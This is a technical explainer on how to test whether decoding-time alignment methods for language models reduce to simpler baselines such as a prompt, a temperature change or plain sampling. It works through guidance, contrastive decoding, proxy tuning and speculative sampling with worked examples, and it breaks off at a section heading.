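# How to tell whether an inference-time alignment method is equivalent to a simpler baseline

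## What it means for a decoding method to be equivalent to a simpler one

Decoding-time alignment, also known as inference-time alignment, is a family of techniques for making a language model safer, more truthful or more helpful without retraining it. These techniques keep the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, fixed and change the procedure that picks words from its output.

Some inference-time alignment methods are equivalent, provably or in effect, to a plain prompt, a change to one numerical setting, or ordinary sampling from the unmodified model. Showing that a method is equivalent to a simpler one is called a reduction. Reductions matter for efficiency, since an elaborate method can need a second model running beside the first. They matter more for safety, because a team that relies on a method needs to know whether it does anything.

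### How a model produces text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and the reply so far, it computes one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

p(v) = exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(u)), with the sum running over every token u.

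*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) uses a toy vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, with scores 3, 2 and 0. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. A program then draws one token at random with those probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next token's probabilities. The survey *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) calls this ancestral sampling; this report calls it plain sampling. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

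The prompt is an input to this calculation, so a different prompt can change every logit at every step. Putting "answer only if you are sure" before a question changes the distribution over replies without changing the weights. The probability of reply y given prompt x is usually written p(y | x).

Temperature is a number that divides the logits before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the toy probabilities become 87.9%, 11.9% and 0.2%; at 2, they flatten to 54.7%, 33.1% and 12.2%. As the temperature falls towards zero, all the probability moves to the top token, which greedy decoding always picks.

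Greedy decoding does not necessarily find the most probable reply. Suppose a reply opens with "Yes" 60% of the time, followed by one of three equally likely endings, and with "No" 40% of the time, followed by a single possible ending. Greedy decoding opens with "Yes" and finishes with a reply of probability 20%, although the "No" reply has probability 40%. (This example will be useful again below.)

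*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) divides decoding-time methods into two groups and gives the standard form of each. Sequence-level methods draw several complete replies and keep the one that a reward model, a separate network that scores text, rates highest. Token-level methods add a weighted reward to each candidate token's log-probability before the softmax, which "tilts" the distribution towards tokens with high reward.

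Ji and colleagues suggest treating decoding as two steps, in which the decoder first chooses a distribution over tokens and then picks a token from it. This lets us ask whether two methods choose the same distribution, even if they share no code or terminology.

### Three kinds of equivalence

People use "equivalent" for claims of very different strength. It helps to have separate names for them: exact, conditional and empirical equivalence.

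Two decoding methods are exactly equivalent if they produce the same output distribution for every input. For example, if a token-level method's reward model scores only the user's question, every candidate token at a given step receives the same reward, say 5. Adding 5 raises the toy scores to 8, 7 and 5. This multiplies each exponential and their total by exp(5), which cancels in the division, so the probabilities remain 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. The method is therefore equivalent to plain sampling, even if it runs a reward model with billions of parameters at every token.

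Conditional equivalence holds only at certain settings, in a limit, or under an assumption about the model. Temperature sampling becomes greedy decoding as the temperature goes to zero. Top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, is greedy decoding when k is 1 and plain sampling when k is the size of the vocabulary.

A less obvious case comes from Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, who looked for the best way to sample when a verifier, such as a set of unit tests, will check the results. They maximised the chance that at least one of k samples passes, with a floor on the diversity of the samples and a ceiling on their implausibility. The optimal distribution over whole replies has the form

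q(y) ∝ p(y)^λ · exp(μ U(y)),

where U(y) is the verifier's score, and λ and μ are constants that the two constraints fix. Now suppose that the model is calibrated in a particular sense: U(y) is a constant plus s times the average log-probability per token, with s positive. For replies of n tokens, exp(μ U(y)) is then just p(y) raised to the power μs/n, times a constant. The whole expression collapses to p(y)^a with a = λ + μs/n, and the verifier has vanished from the formula.

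Even then, the result is a power of the whole reply's probability, which is not quite what a model's temperature setting produces. In the Yes/No example, squaring the reply probabilities and renormalising gives "No" a probability of 57%. Applying a temperature of 0.5 token by token, which squares and renormalises the probabilities at each step, gives it 31%. Papagiannis and colleagues state that ordinary temperature sampling approximates their optimum well when the correction for the rest of the text varies little between candidate tokens, and matches it exactly when the correction does not vary.

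The equivalence also depends heavily on the calibration assumption. If the model assigns two programs the same probability p and only one passes its tests, a verifier can separate them but raising p to a power cannot. In code-generation experiments, a decoder that also scored short continuations had the best pass rate in 16 of 18 settings. This is some evidence that looking ahead helps beyond adjusting temperature, but the decoder also switches between temperatures as it generates, so the result doesn't show which feature caused the improvement.

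Empirical equivalence is the weakest claim. It means the distributions differ but the benchmark scores are indistinguishable. The dispute over min-p is an example. *Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) proposed this sampler, which discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. With the fraction at 0.1, the cut-off in the toy example is 7%, so min-p removes token c and raises a and b to 73.1% and 26.9%, which is a different distribution. The paper reported that human raters consistently scored min-p above top-p, a common sampler that keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

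*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) reanalysed those ratings, concentrating on the setting meant to favour diversity. It tested whether min-p beat a baseline in twelve comparisons, and one result remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The paper then compared four samplers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, across nine models, 31 temperatures and up to six further settings per sampler. When each sampler's best score was taken from the same number of settings, min-p was "largely indistinguishable" from the rest. The min-p team objected that the prompt format was wrong for most of the models. A rerun with the standard format gave nearly the same results, except that min-p scored higher on 2 of 12 models.

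The case against a general advantage is strong, but it does not prove equality, because failing to detect a difference is weaker than showing that any difference is small. Showing that requires an equivalence test with the margin fixed in advance.

Two methods can belong to a common framework without being equivalent. *Composable Decoding on the Probability Simplex* (2026) derives greedy decoding, softmax sampling, top-k and top-p from a single optimisation problem by varying its penalty and constraints. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) fits best-of-N (the keep-the-best-reply method above), contrastive decoding and several others into one template. Greedy decoding and plain sampling are still different methods, even though they share a formula. A reduction has to show that two methods coincide at the settings people actually use.

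### Total variation distance

To say how far apart two distributions are, one needs a measure, and total variation distance suits this purpose best. For distributions P and Q over replies, it is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of replies ("all the replies containing an insult", for instance). An equivalent formula is easier to compute:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|.

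Total variation distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no reply in common. For one token of the toy example, the distance between plain sampling and min-p is 0.035, which is the probability of the discarded token.

The distance puts a ceiling on how much any score can differ. Let f(y) be a score between 0 and 1: whether the answer is right, how harmless a judge finds it, anything that depends only on the reply and the prompt. The difference in expected score is

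Σ f(y) (P(y) − Q(y)).

This sum is largest when f is 1 wherever P exceeds Q and 0 everywhere else. It then equals TV(P, Q), so no score can have a larger expected gap. If TV(P, Q) is zero, the expected gap is zero on every metric, regardless of how each method produces its replies. A method that uses three reward models and a search tree has the same expected scores as a simpler method with the same distribution over replies. The conclusion also holds for metrics computed from several independent replies, such as a majority vote. It does not extend to speed or cost, which are not properties of the text.

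Two methods with equal expected scores can still get different measured scores. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 500 questions correctly, the difference in score between two independent runs of the same sampler has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, which is the size of many published gains.

The converse does not hold, because two samplers can write almost entirely different texts and still get the same number of mathematics problems right. Suppose the toy scores recurred for a hundred consecutive tokens. Plain sampling would leave token c out of only about 3% of texts, while min-p would leave it out of all of them, so the total variation distance between the two distributions over whole texts would be about 0.97.

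### When equivalence is the goal

Some decoding methods are useful because they are exactly equivalent to a simpler one. In speculative sampling, a small draft model proposes several tokens and a large model checks them together. The rule for accepting tokens provably preserves the large model's distribution. The user wants the same text sooner, so any change in quality, even an improvement, would indicate a bug.

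Based on their reduction, Papagiannis and colleagues also recommend that where calibration holds, the verifier be replaced with a single number fitted offline, which adds no overhead at sampling time.

A decoding method that samples from the unmodified model's distribution cannot change the model's behaviour on average. If a safety method of this kind appears to make the model safer, the result needs another explanation, such as chance, an error in the code, or a baseline with a different prompt. If a method is instead equivalent to adding a prompt or lowering the temperature, the improvement may be real, but the proposed explanation for it is wrong and there is no reason to use the more complex method.

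### The baselines to consider

Six simple procedures cover most of what an elaborate method might turn out to be.

- Plain sampling from the same model with the same prompt. This is the baseline for any claim that the method changes anything at all.
- Greedy decoding, which is often the better comparison for tasks with one right answer.
- A lower temperature. Many methods sharpen the distribution as a side effect, and sharpening alone can help. Welleck and colleagues cite a comparison of samplers on Llama 2 models in which temperature sampling usually beat the more intricate ones at tasks such as code generation and translation.
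- A prompt. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models*, describe URIAL, a method that consists of one system prompt and three worked examples. It brought models with no alignment training to a level comparable with fine-tuned ones, so a weak prompt makes an unfairly easy opponent.
- A fixed bias on some tokens. Adding b to a token's logit multiplies its odds by exp(b), whatever the context. OpenAI offers this as a setting from −100 to 100 on supported models. A method that mostly makes a model say "sorry" or "however" more often may be doing little else.
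- More samples with a vote. If each answer to a two-way question is right 60% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is right 64.8% of the time. A method that calls the model three times should at least beat that.

Some of these comparisons are impossible on closed models. According to OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k, and ignores them. A temperature sweep on that model would compare one distribution with itself, and someone who hadn't read the documentation might conclude that temperature has no effect.

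### The order of an audit

An audit goes from the cheapest and most conclusive check to the most expensive and least conclusive.

1. Distribution. Write down the distribution that the method samples from, with every constant in place, and simplify. Terms that are the same for every candidate token cancel here, and sometimes the audit is over within a page of algebra.
2. Proof. If the method comes with a guarantee of exactness, check the steps and the conditions, and above all which distribution the guarantee is about. A correct proof of exactness for the wrong target can sink a method's central claim.
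3. Code. Test whether the program samples from the distribution in the paper. A bug can create a difference where the mathematics allows none, and can just as easily remove one.
4. Ablations. Take out the component that supposedly does the work, or replace it with something that carries no information, and see whether the behaviour changes.
5. Baselines. Compare the method with the simple procedures above, giving each the same tuning effort and the same computing budget. In one of the min-p evaluations, as Schaeffer and colleagues found, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as temperature alone.

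A benchmark comparison is a poor place to begin, though many papers start there. If nobody has checked the code first, a measured gain might come from the method, a bug, or mismatched temperatures. The min-p sweeps took about 6,000 GPU hours and showed only how the samplers score on one benchmark.

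## Methods that add and subtract logits, and when they reduce to a prompt or a temperature

Many inference-time methods run two forward passes for every token, with different prompts, inputs or models, and add or subtract the resulting logits. The first step in auditing such a method is to write out its next-token distribution, which shows what simpler methods it might be equivalent to.

### The general form

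Let z1 and z2 be the logits from the two passes, and let a be a number that sets the strength. The combined logits are

z = (1 + a)·z1 − a·z2 = z1 + a·(z1 − z2).

The second version is easier to interpret because it starts with the first pass's logits and adds their difference from the second pass's logits, multiplied by a. After the softmax, the probability of token v is proportional to p1(v)^(1+a) / p2(v)^a.

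Suppose the first pass gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the second gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and a is 1. The combined probabilities are about 0.39, 0.42 and 0.19. The middle token is now the most likely, because the first pass gives it a higher probability than the second pass does.

### Methods that fit the formula

Classifier-free guidance began as a way to make image generators follow their captions more closely. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) applied it to text. The first pass takes the prompt and the reply so far as input, while the second takes only the reply so far. The paper's strength setting γ equals 1 + a. A variant gives the second pass a "negative prompt", such as a chatbot's default instructions, to exaggerate what is different about the new instructions.

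*Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents adversarial contrastive decoding, which tunes two system prompts made of numerical vectors instead of words. The safeguarding prompt makes the model refuse harmful requests, and the adversarial prompt makes it comply with everything. The method multiplies the logits from the adversarial prompt by α and subtracts them from the logits from the safeguarding prompt, giving zS − α·zA.

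These coefficients add up to 1 − α, not 1, so the expression is equivalent to the general form with a = α/(1 − α), sampled at a temperature of 1/(1 − α). Zhang and colleagues recommend an α of 0.4 or 0.5. At 0.5, a is 1 and the temperature is 2, so even if the two prompts give identical logits for a harmless request, the method still samples at temperature 2. The extra temperature has no effect under greedy decoding.

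*Unlocking Decoding-time Controllability* (Fu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to several objectives at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, with a pair of opposed prompts for each objective. An auditor can examine each pair separately.

Other methods use two models. Alignment training usually maximises a reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. The ideal result multiplies the starting model's probability for each reply by exp(r/β), where r is the reply's reward, and renormalises. Replacing β with β/λ raises that factor to the power λ. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, pointed out that the factor is, up to a constant, the aligned model's probability divided by the starting model's. Anyone who has both models can therefore imitate a different β without retraining, by using the logits

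λ·z(aligned) + (1 − λ)·z(starting).

This is the general form with a = λ − 1. Values of λ between 0 and 1 blend the two models, and values above 1 extrapolate beyond the aligned one. The imitation is only approximate because it reweights one token at a time, while the theory involves reweighting whole replies. *DeRaDiff* (2026) applies the same idea to image-generating diffusion models.

*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that uses the same pair of models. At each step, it picks the token whose log-probability rose most from the starting model to the aligned one, ignoring tokens that are implausible under the aligned model. This is greedy decoding from the general form as a goes to infinity, because the term a·(z1 − z2) then dominates z1.

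| Method | First pass | Second pass | a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | With the prompt | Without it, or with a negative prompt | γ − 1 |
| Adversarial contrastive decoding | Safeguarding prompt | Adversarial prompt | α/(1 − α), at temperature 1/(1 − α) |
| Decoding-time realignment | Aligned model | Starting model | λ − 1 |
| Alignment-aware decoding | Aligned model | Starting model | Infinite, with greedy choice among plausible tokens |

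Proxy tuning needs three passes. Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, wanted the effect of fine-tuning a large model without touching its weights. They fine-tuned a small model and added the resulting change in its logits to the large model's logits:

z(large) + z(small, tuned) − z(small, untuned).

Emulated fine-tuning, the subject of *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023), uses the same equation.

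### The collapses

Two sets of logits count as the same here if they differ only by a constant added to every token's logit, since that constant cancels in the softmax. The general form reduces to something simpler in the following cases.

- **Plain prompting.** If a = 0, or if both passes give the same logits, then z = z1 and the second pass does nothing.
- **A lower temperature.** If the second pass is uniform, it subtracts the same amount from every token, which leaves (1 + a)·z1. That is sampling from the first pass at temperature 1/(1 + a). With probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a = 1, the method squares each one and renormalises, giving 0.658, 0.237 and 0.105. A temperature of 0.5 gives exactly the same numbers.
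- **Another temperature.** If the second pass is a flattened copy of the first, then z2 = c·z1 for some c between 0 and 1, and the temperature is 1/(1 + a(1 − c)). With c = 0.5 and a = 1 this is about 0.67, and the three probabilities become 0.58, 0.27 and 0.15. If c changes from step to step, so does the temperature.
- **A fixed token bias.** If z1 − z2 is the same vector b in every context, then z = z1 + a·b. The second pass could be a list of numbers, computed once.

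The last two can occur together. If z2 = c·z1 − b, the result is a temperature change plus a fixed bias.

Proxy tuning reduces to a single model in two cases. If tuning did not change the small model, the result is the untuned large model. If the large model and the small untuned model agree, their logits cancel and only the small tuned model is left. The second case follows from a regrouping that Liu, Han and colleagues give, which adds the difference between the large and small untuned models' logits to the small tuned model's logits.

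A method can reduce to a simpler baseline at some steps and not at others. Berdoz and colleagues designed a beam-search version of their method, which keeps several partial replies at once, to do this. Where the next token is highly predictable, they set the second pass's distribution to uniform, so the aligned model's own ranking decides. In the standard version, a token is plausible if its probability is at least a tenth of the top token's (the min-p cut-off). When the top token has more than 91% probability, no other token can qualify, so the method picks the same token as greedy decoding.

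A gain that appears under greedy decoding cannot be explained by a change in temperature, because temperature never changes which token has the highest logit. A fixed token bias could explain it, because adding a bias can change which token that is.

### A worked collapse in classifier-free guidance

Sanchez and colleagues tested guidance on a suite of standard benchmarks, mostly with short answers. They started the second pass at the prompt's last token instead of removing the whole prompt. This choice has a large effect on what the method does.

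Consider a benchmark of yes/no questions whose prompts all end with "Answer:". For the first token of the reply, the second pass sees only the colon. It returns the same logits, call them c, for every question. Subtracting them is a fixed token bias, and the factor (1 + a) is a temperature change, which does not affect which answer ranks higher. With γ = 1.5, the model answers "yes" when

z1(yes) − z1(no) > ⅓·(c(yes) − c(no)).

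The right-hand side is a single number, so on this kind of benchmark the second pass only moves the threshold between "yes" and "no". Adding one constant to the logit for "yes" would give identical answers.

BoolQ, one of the benchmarks in the suite, has this form in the standard test software. Guidance raised GPT-2 small's accuracy on it from 48.7% to 57.0%, but lowered the accuracy of all four LLaMA models by 1.3 to 2.7 points. Moving a threshold can easily raise or lower accuracy, depending on where the threshold started. Sanchez and colleagues explain guidance in general as a closer focus on the prompt, but these results can be explained without that.

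The reduction does not extend to every benchmark. In LAMBADA, the model must predict the missing last word of a passage. The token before that word varies, so the second pass varies too. Guidance raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 73.6% to 81.3%, and temperature cannot explain the gain because the test counts only the top-ranked word. But the second pass still receives only one token of the passage, so when the missing word is a single token, a lookup table with one row for each possible preceding token would replace that pass exactly. On LAMBADA, guidance corrects for words that tend to follow the previous word regardless of the passage. This correction is useful, but much simpler than the general description of the method suggests.

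### Measuring the distance to a collapse

Real methods rarely satisfy a collapse exactly, so the useful question is how close they come. A regression can answer it. Run the method on a varied set of prompts, and at every step record the original logits z1 and the combined logits z. Then fit

z(v) − z1(v) = k·z1(v) + b(v) + m + remainder,

where k is one number for the whole dataset, b(v) is one number per token in the vocabulary, and m is a constant for each step that the softmax will ignore. The slope k corresponds to a temperature of 1/(1 + k), and b is the fixed token bias. A slope of 0.4 with almost no remainder would mean that the method is close to sampling at a temperature of 0.71.

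Some care is needed to make the fit meaningful:

- Weight each token by its probability. A vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them irrelevant at any given step, and without weights they would dominate the fit.
- Estimate k and b on one set of prompts and measure the remainder on another, because b has as many free numbers as the vocabulary has tokens.
- Report the total variation distance between the method's next-token distribution and the fitted one, as well as the share of variance left over. A small average remainder can hide a large one at the single token where a reply turns into a refusal.
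- Generate text with the fitted temperature and bias, and score it on the method's own benchmarks.

The regression does not apply to alignment-aware decoding because the combined logits are infinite. The simplest substitute is to measure the share of steps at which alignment-aware decoding and greedy decoding pick different tokens.

Sanchez and colleagues found that guidance lowered the average entropy of the next-token distribution, a measure of how spread out it is, from 5.4 to 4.7. Guidance also changed the order of the top tokens somewhat, and they concluded that it does not simply act as a temperature. The reordering does rule out exact equivalence to a temperature change, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from sharpening the distribution.

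Their programming experiments tested a small code model, CodeGen-350M, on 164 Python problems at several temperatures and guidance strengths. The table gives the percentage of problems that a single sample solves.

| γ | Temperature 0.2 | Temperature 0.6 | Temperature 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no guidance) | 11.0 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| 1.1 | 11.8 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| 1.5 | 10.9 | 9.9 | 8.0 |
| 2.0 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 7.4 |

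At a temperature of 0.6, guidance adds about one point. Turning guidance off and lowering the temperature to 0.2 adds two points and uses half the compute. At 0.2, the best guidance strength adds only another 0.8 points, roughly one problem out of 164. So on this task, lowering the temperature gives most of the improvement that guidance gives at higher temperatures.

Strong guidance also has a harmful effect beyond lowering the temperature. If γ = 2 only halved the temperature, the guided result at temperature 0.6 would match an unguided run at 0.3, which should fall between 8.9% and 11.0%, but the guided result was 7.6%.

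### What remains when no collapse applies

If a method is far from every case in which it reduces to a simpler baseline, its second pass contributes something that depends on the context. That contribution may still be useless, or may come from a different source than the one given in the method's description. Ablations of the second pass are the main evidence on both points.

#### Proxy tuning and the small tuned model

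Liu, Han and colleagues used the tuned and untuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models to steer the untuned 13-billion and 70-billion versions. Averaged over five measures of instruction-following, arithmetic, toxicity and truthfulness, the method closed 91% of the gap between the untuned 13B model and its officially tuned version, and 88% of the gap for the 70B.

The small tuned model alone is the more informative baseline. By the same calculation from the published scores, it closes about 87% of the 13B gap and 76% of the 70B gap. The contrast between large and small models therefore adds around 4 percentage points at 13B and 12 at 70B. If computation per token is proportional to parameter count, steering the 13B model takes nearly four times as much as running the small tuned model, and steering the 70B model takes twelve times as much.

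On code, steering a larger model with the contrast mostly gave worse results than using the small code model alone. The small model solved 68.9% of problems on one benchmark and 53.6% on another, with ten attempts per problem. The steered 13B model solved 65.7% and 42.8%, and the steered 70B model solved 70.7% and 50.6%. Liu, Han and colleagues suggest that larger-scale general pretraining stops helping once a model has specialised.

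The method does better when the large model knows much more than the small one. The small model scored 55.8% after fine-tuning on trivia questions, while the steered 70B model scored 62.7%. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) adapts proxy tuning to models with different vocabularies. There, a pair of 1B models steered Llama 3.1 8B to consistently better results than the base model or the small tuned model. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* reports that the combination captured nearly 70% of the available gain in factual accuracy over the small tuned model.

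A fixed token bias can't explain all of this. Liu, Han and colleagues also tuned the small model on arithmetic solutions that end with four hash marks and the answer, and over 99% of the steered models' solutions followed that format. A constant bias large enough to produce the hash marks at the end would also have produced them in the middle.

"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" also steers GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about recent news, reweighting only the letters A to D. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%. The small tuned model scored only 37.2%, so the steered model is clearly not just reproducing its answers. But if GPT-3.5 chose some letters too often, applying the same correction to the four letters on every question could also raise its score. Replacing each question's adjustment with the average adjustment would show whether a constant correction is enough.

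#### Contrastive safety prompts

Zhang and colleagues varied both prompts on a Llama 2 model without safety training, using 100 harmful requests from each of several benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of harmless replies on two of these benchmarks.

| First pass | Second pass | AdvBench | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten safe prompt | None | 52 | 36 |
| Handwritten safe prompt | Tuned adversarial prompt | 82 | 87 |
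| No prompt | Tuned adversarial prompt | 18 | 15 |
| Tuned safeguarding prompt | No prompt | 92 | 68 |
| Tuned safeguarding prompt | Tuned adversarial prompt | 96 | 95 |

When the first prompt is handwritten, the second pass clearly has an effect, adding 30 points on one benchmark and 51 on the other. But it isn't enough without a safe prompt in the first pass.

The most important baseline for testing whether the method reduces to a prompt is the tuned safeguarding prompt alone (a = 0). Zhang and colleagues show it only in a bar chart, where it does better than the handwritten prompt. Their headline improvement of over 20 points is relative to the handwritten prompt, so it combines the benefits of a better prompt and of subtraction. On a Llama 3 model without safety training, the adversarial prompt contributes less, since subtracting the logits of an unprompted pass already gave 97% and 98%,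 against 98% and 100% for the full method.

#### Realignment and alignment-aware decoding

Decoding-time realignment is meant to imitate a model retrained with a different penalty, so it can be compared directly with one. Liu, Guo and colleagues retrained summarisation models at several penalty strengths and had a larger model judge 1,000 summaries from each. The imitations and the retrained models had similar win rates, even for λ well above 1. A team can therefore use the second pass temporarily to search for a good λ, then retrain one model at the corresponding penalty strength to avoid doubling the computation during decoding. In other tests, large values of λ produced garbled text.

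Berdoz and colleagues tested whether alignment-aware decoding needs the specific model that alignment training started from. They replaced it with smaller chat models from the same family and kept the 8B aligned model in the first pass. The scores below come from reward models, and higher is better.

| Second pass | Argilla | Skywork | Nectar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (greedy decoding) | 2.55 | 13.64 | 2.12 |
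| 1B chat model | 2.79 | 13.08 | 2.65 |
| 3B chat model | 2.46 | 10.88 | 2.51 |
| The 8B starting model | 5.90 | 19.27 | 3.70 |

When the second pass uses the wrong model, most of the gain disappears, and on Skywork the result is worse than greedy decoding. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from the change that alignment training made, rather than from subtracting just any weaker model. However, the replacement models also differ in size and training data, which may account for some of the drop.

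The benefit of alignment-aware decoding depends on how the aligned model was trained. The main experiments trained only a small set of added weights. When Berdoz and colleagues trained all the weights of a 3B model, the method's lead over greedy decoding on Argilla shrank from 3.16 to 1.61. They also tested a version of emulated fine-tuning that uses the starting model in two of its three roles, which makes it equivalent to decoding-time realignment. With all the weights trained at 3B, this finite-strength version scored higher than alignment-aware decoding on one of the six datasets. With models trained by a different algorithm, PPO, alignment-aware decoding scored lower than greedy decoding on Skywork (3.02 versus 7.22).

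Reward-model scores also favour a method that maximises an implicit reward. Human raters preferred alignment-aware decoding to greedy decoding in 58.7% of comparisons, a real advantage but a smaller one than the reward-model scores suggest.

### A method that mixes probabilities

Some two-model methods don't fit the general form, but writing out their distributions is just as useful. *To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) proposes BlendIn, which intervenes only at steps where an unaligned base model's top token has a probability below 0.4. At those steps, it averages the probabilities of the base model and a smaller aligned guidance model, then picks the token with the highest average. BlendIn builds on NUDGING, a simpler method that takes the guidance model's top token at the same steps.

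Let g be the probability the guidance model assigns to its top token, and h the probability the base model assigns to its own. BlendIn gives the guidance model a weight w of at least g/(g + h). The guidance model's top token therefore scores at least w·g, while any other token scores at most w·(1 − g) + (1 − w)·h. The guidance model's top token must win whenever g(2g − 1) > h². Since h is below 0.4, this holds for every g above about 0.63. So if the two models share a vocabulary, BlendIn and NUDGING must choose the same token at those steps, and can differ only where both models are unsure.

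The test results fit this analysis. On samples of 100 questions, Gan and colleagues report improvements of up to 50%, the largest being from 10 correct answers to 15. On the full test sets, they compared the two methods using three pairs of models and three benchmarks. The two methods' scores were identical to two decimal places in six of the nine comparisons and differed by one or two points in the other three, well within the margin of error.

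## Speculative sampling and why an exact verifier cancels the draft model

Speculative sampling runs two models, as proxy tuning and BlendIn do, but only the large one, called the target model, determines the distribution of the text users read. An alignment method that changes only the small draft model therefore doesn't change that distribution.

### The algorithm

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, and Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, independently developed speculative sampling. Both start from the fact that a large model has to read all its weights from memory to generate one token, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Scoring several proposed tokens together requires reading the weights only once, so it takes about as long as generating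 a single token.

Let p be the target's next-token distribution and q the draft's. One round goes as follows:

1. The draft model generates a few tokens, say four, by plain sampling from q.
2. The target model processes all four in one pass, which gives p at each of their positions and at the position after them.
3. Going from left to right, the program accepts each proposed token x with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)).
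4. At the first rejection, it discards that token and every later one. It then draws a replacement from the residual distribution, which is max(0, p − q) rescaled to add up to 1.
5. If it accepts all four tokens, it draws a fifth directly from p.

Each round produces at least one token, so the target never needs more passes than in plain sampling. Chen and colleagues sped up Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, by a factor of 2 to 2.5 with a 4-billion-parameter draft. (Their paper uses p for the draft and q for the target, which is worth checking before comparing formulas.)

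### Proof of exactness

A token x can reach the output in two ways. The draft can propose it and the program accept it, which happens with probability

q(x) · min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(p(x), q(x)).

Or the program can reject whatever the draft proposed and then draw x as the replacement. The probability of a rejection is

R = 1 − Σ min(p(u), q(u)) = Σ max(0, p(u) − q(u)).

R is also the number that rescales the residual distribution, so it cancels. The second route contributes R · max(0, p(x) − q(x))/R, or just max(0, p(x) − q(x)). The total is

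min(p(x), q(x)) + max(0, p(x) − q(x)) = p(x).

If p(x) is larger than q(x), the two terms are q(x) and p(x) − q(x). Otherwise they are p(x) and 0.

The result extends from one token to a whole reply. Each new token comes from either the accept-or-replace procedure or step 5, and both sample it from exactly the distribution p given the text already fixed. Multiplying these token probabilities together gives the target's probability for the whole reply. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2024) prove this formally in *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm*. The program has to discard the draft tokens after a rejection because the draft model generated them to follow the rejected token.

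The proof holds for any draft model, even a table of word pairs or a random number generator. But q must be the distribution that the proposed tokens came from, including any temperature setting, and p must be the target model's distribution after its own prompt, temperature and top-p setting. Programs make rounding errors, so Chen and colleagues claim exactness only "within hardware numerics".

*When Is a Draft Accepted?* (2026) describes how, at temperature zero, the program accepts a proposal only if it is the target's top token. After a rejection, the program outputs that top token, so the result is greedy decoding from the target.

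The rejection probability R equals the total variation distance between p and q, TV(p, q). Yin and colleagues proved that no exact accept-or-replace rule with a single draft can reject less often. So if a method of this kind accepts more than 1 − TV(p, q) of its proposals on average, it is not sampling from p.

### A worked example

Suppose a user makes a harmful request, and the target model opens its reply with "Sure" 60% of the time, "Here" 30% of the time and "Sorry" 10% of the time. Draft model A, which has had some safety training, opens with "Sorry" 50% of the time, and draft model B, which has had more, does so 80% of the time.

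| | Sure | Here | Sorry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Draft A proposes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Accepted from A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Replacements | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Output with A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Draft B proposes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Accepted from B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Replacements | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Output with B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 |

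The program accepts 60% of draft A's proposals and 30% of draft B's, but the output distribution is the same with either draft. Draft B proposes "Sorry" more often, but the program accepts it one time in eight, compared with one in five for draft A.

The extra safety training does slow sampling. If the acceptance rate a is the same at every position, a round with four proposals yields (1 − a⁵)/(1 − a) tokens on average. This gives 2.3 tokens per target pass with draft A and 1.4 with draft B.

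### What this means for alignment methods

Under exact verification, the possible changes have simple effects:

- Aligning or prompting only the draft leaves the text's distribution as it was. The speed changes, usually for the worse, because the draft now agrees less with the target.
- Prompting only the target gives the same distribution as prompting the target without speculation.
- Prompting both also gives that distribution, and the matching prompts should recover some of the lost speed.
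- Reweighting the target's probabilities with a reward, and using the reweighted distribution in both the acceptance test and the residual, gives exactly the reweighted distribution. Any change in behaviour comes from the reward.

The first thing to check in a speculative alignment method is which distribution serves as p. If it is the unmodified target model's distribution and the residual matches, the audit can stop there.

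### Kadadekar's test with a reversed draft

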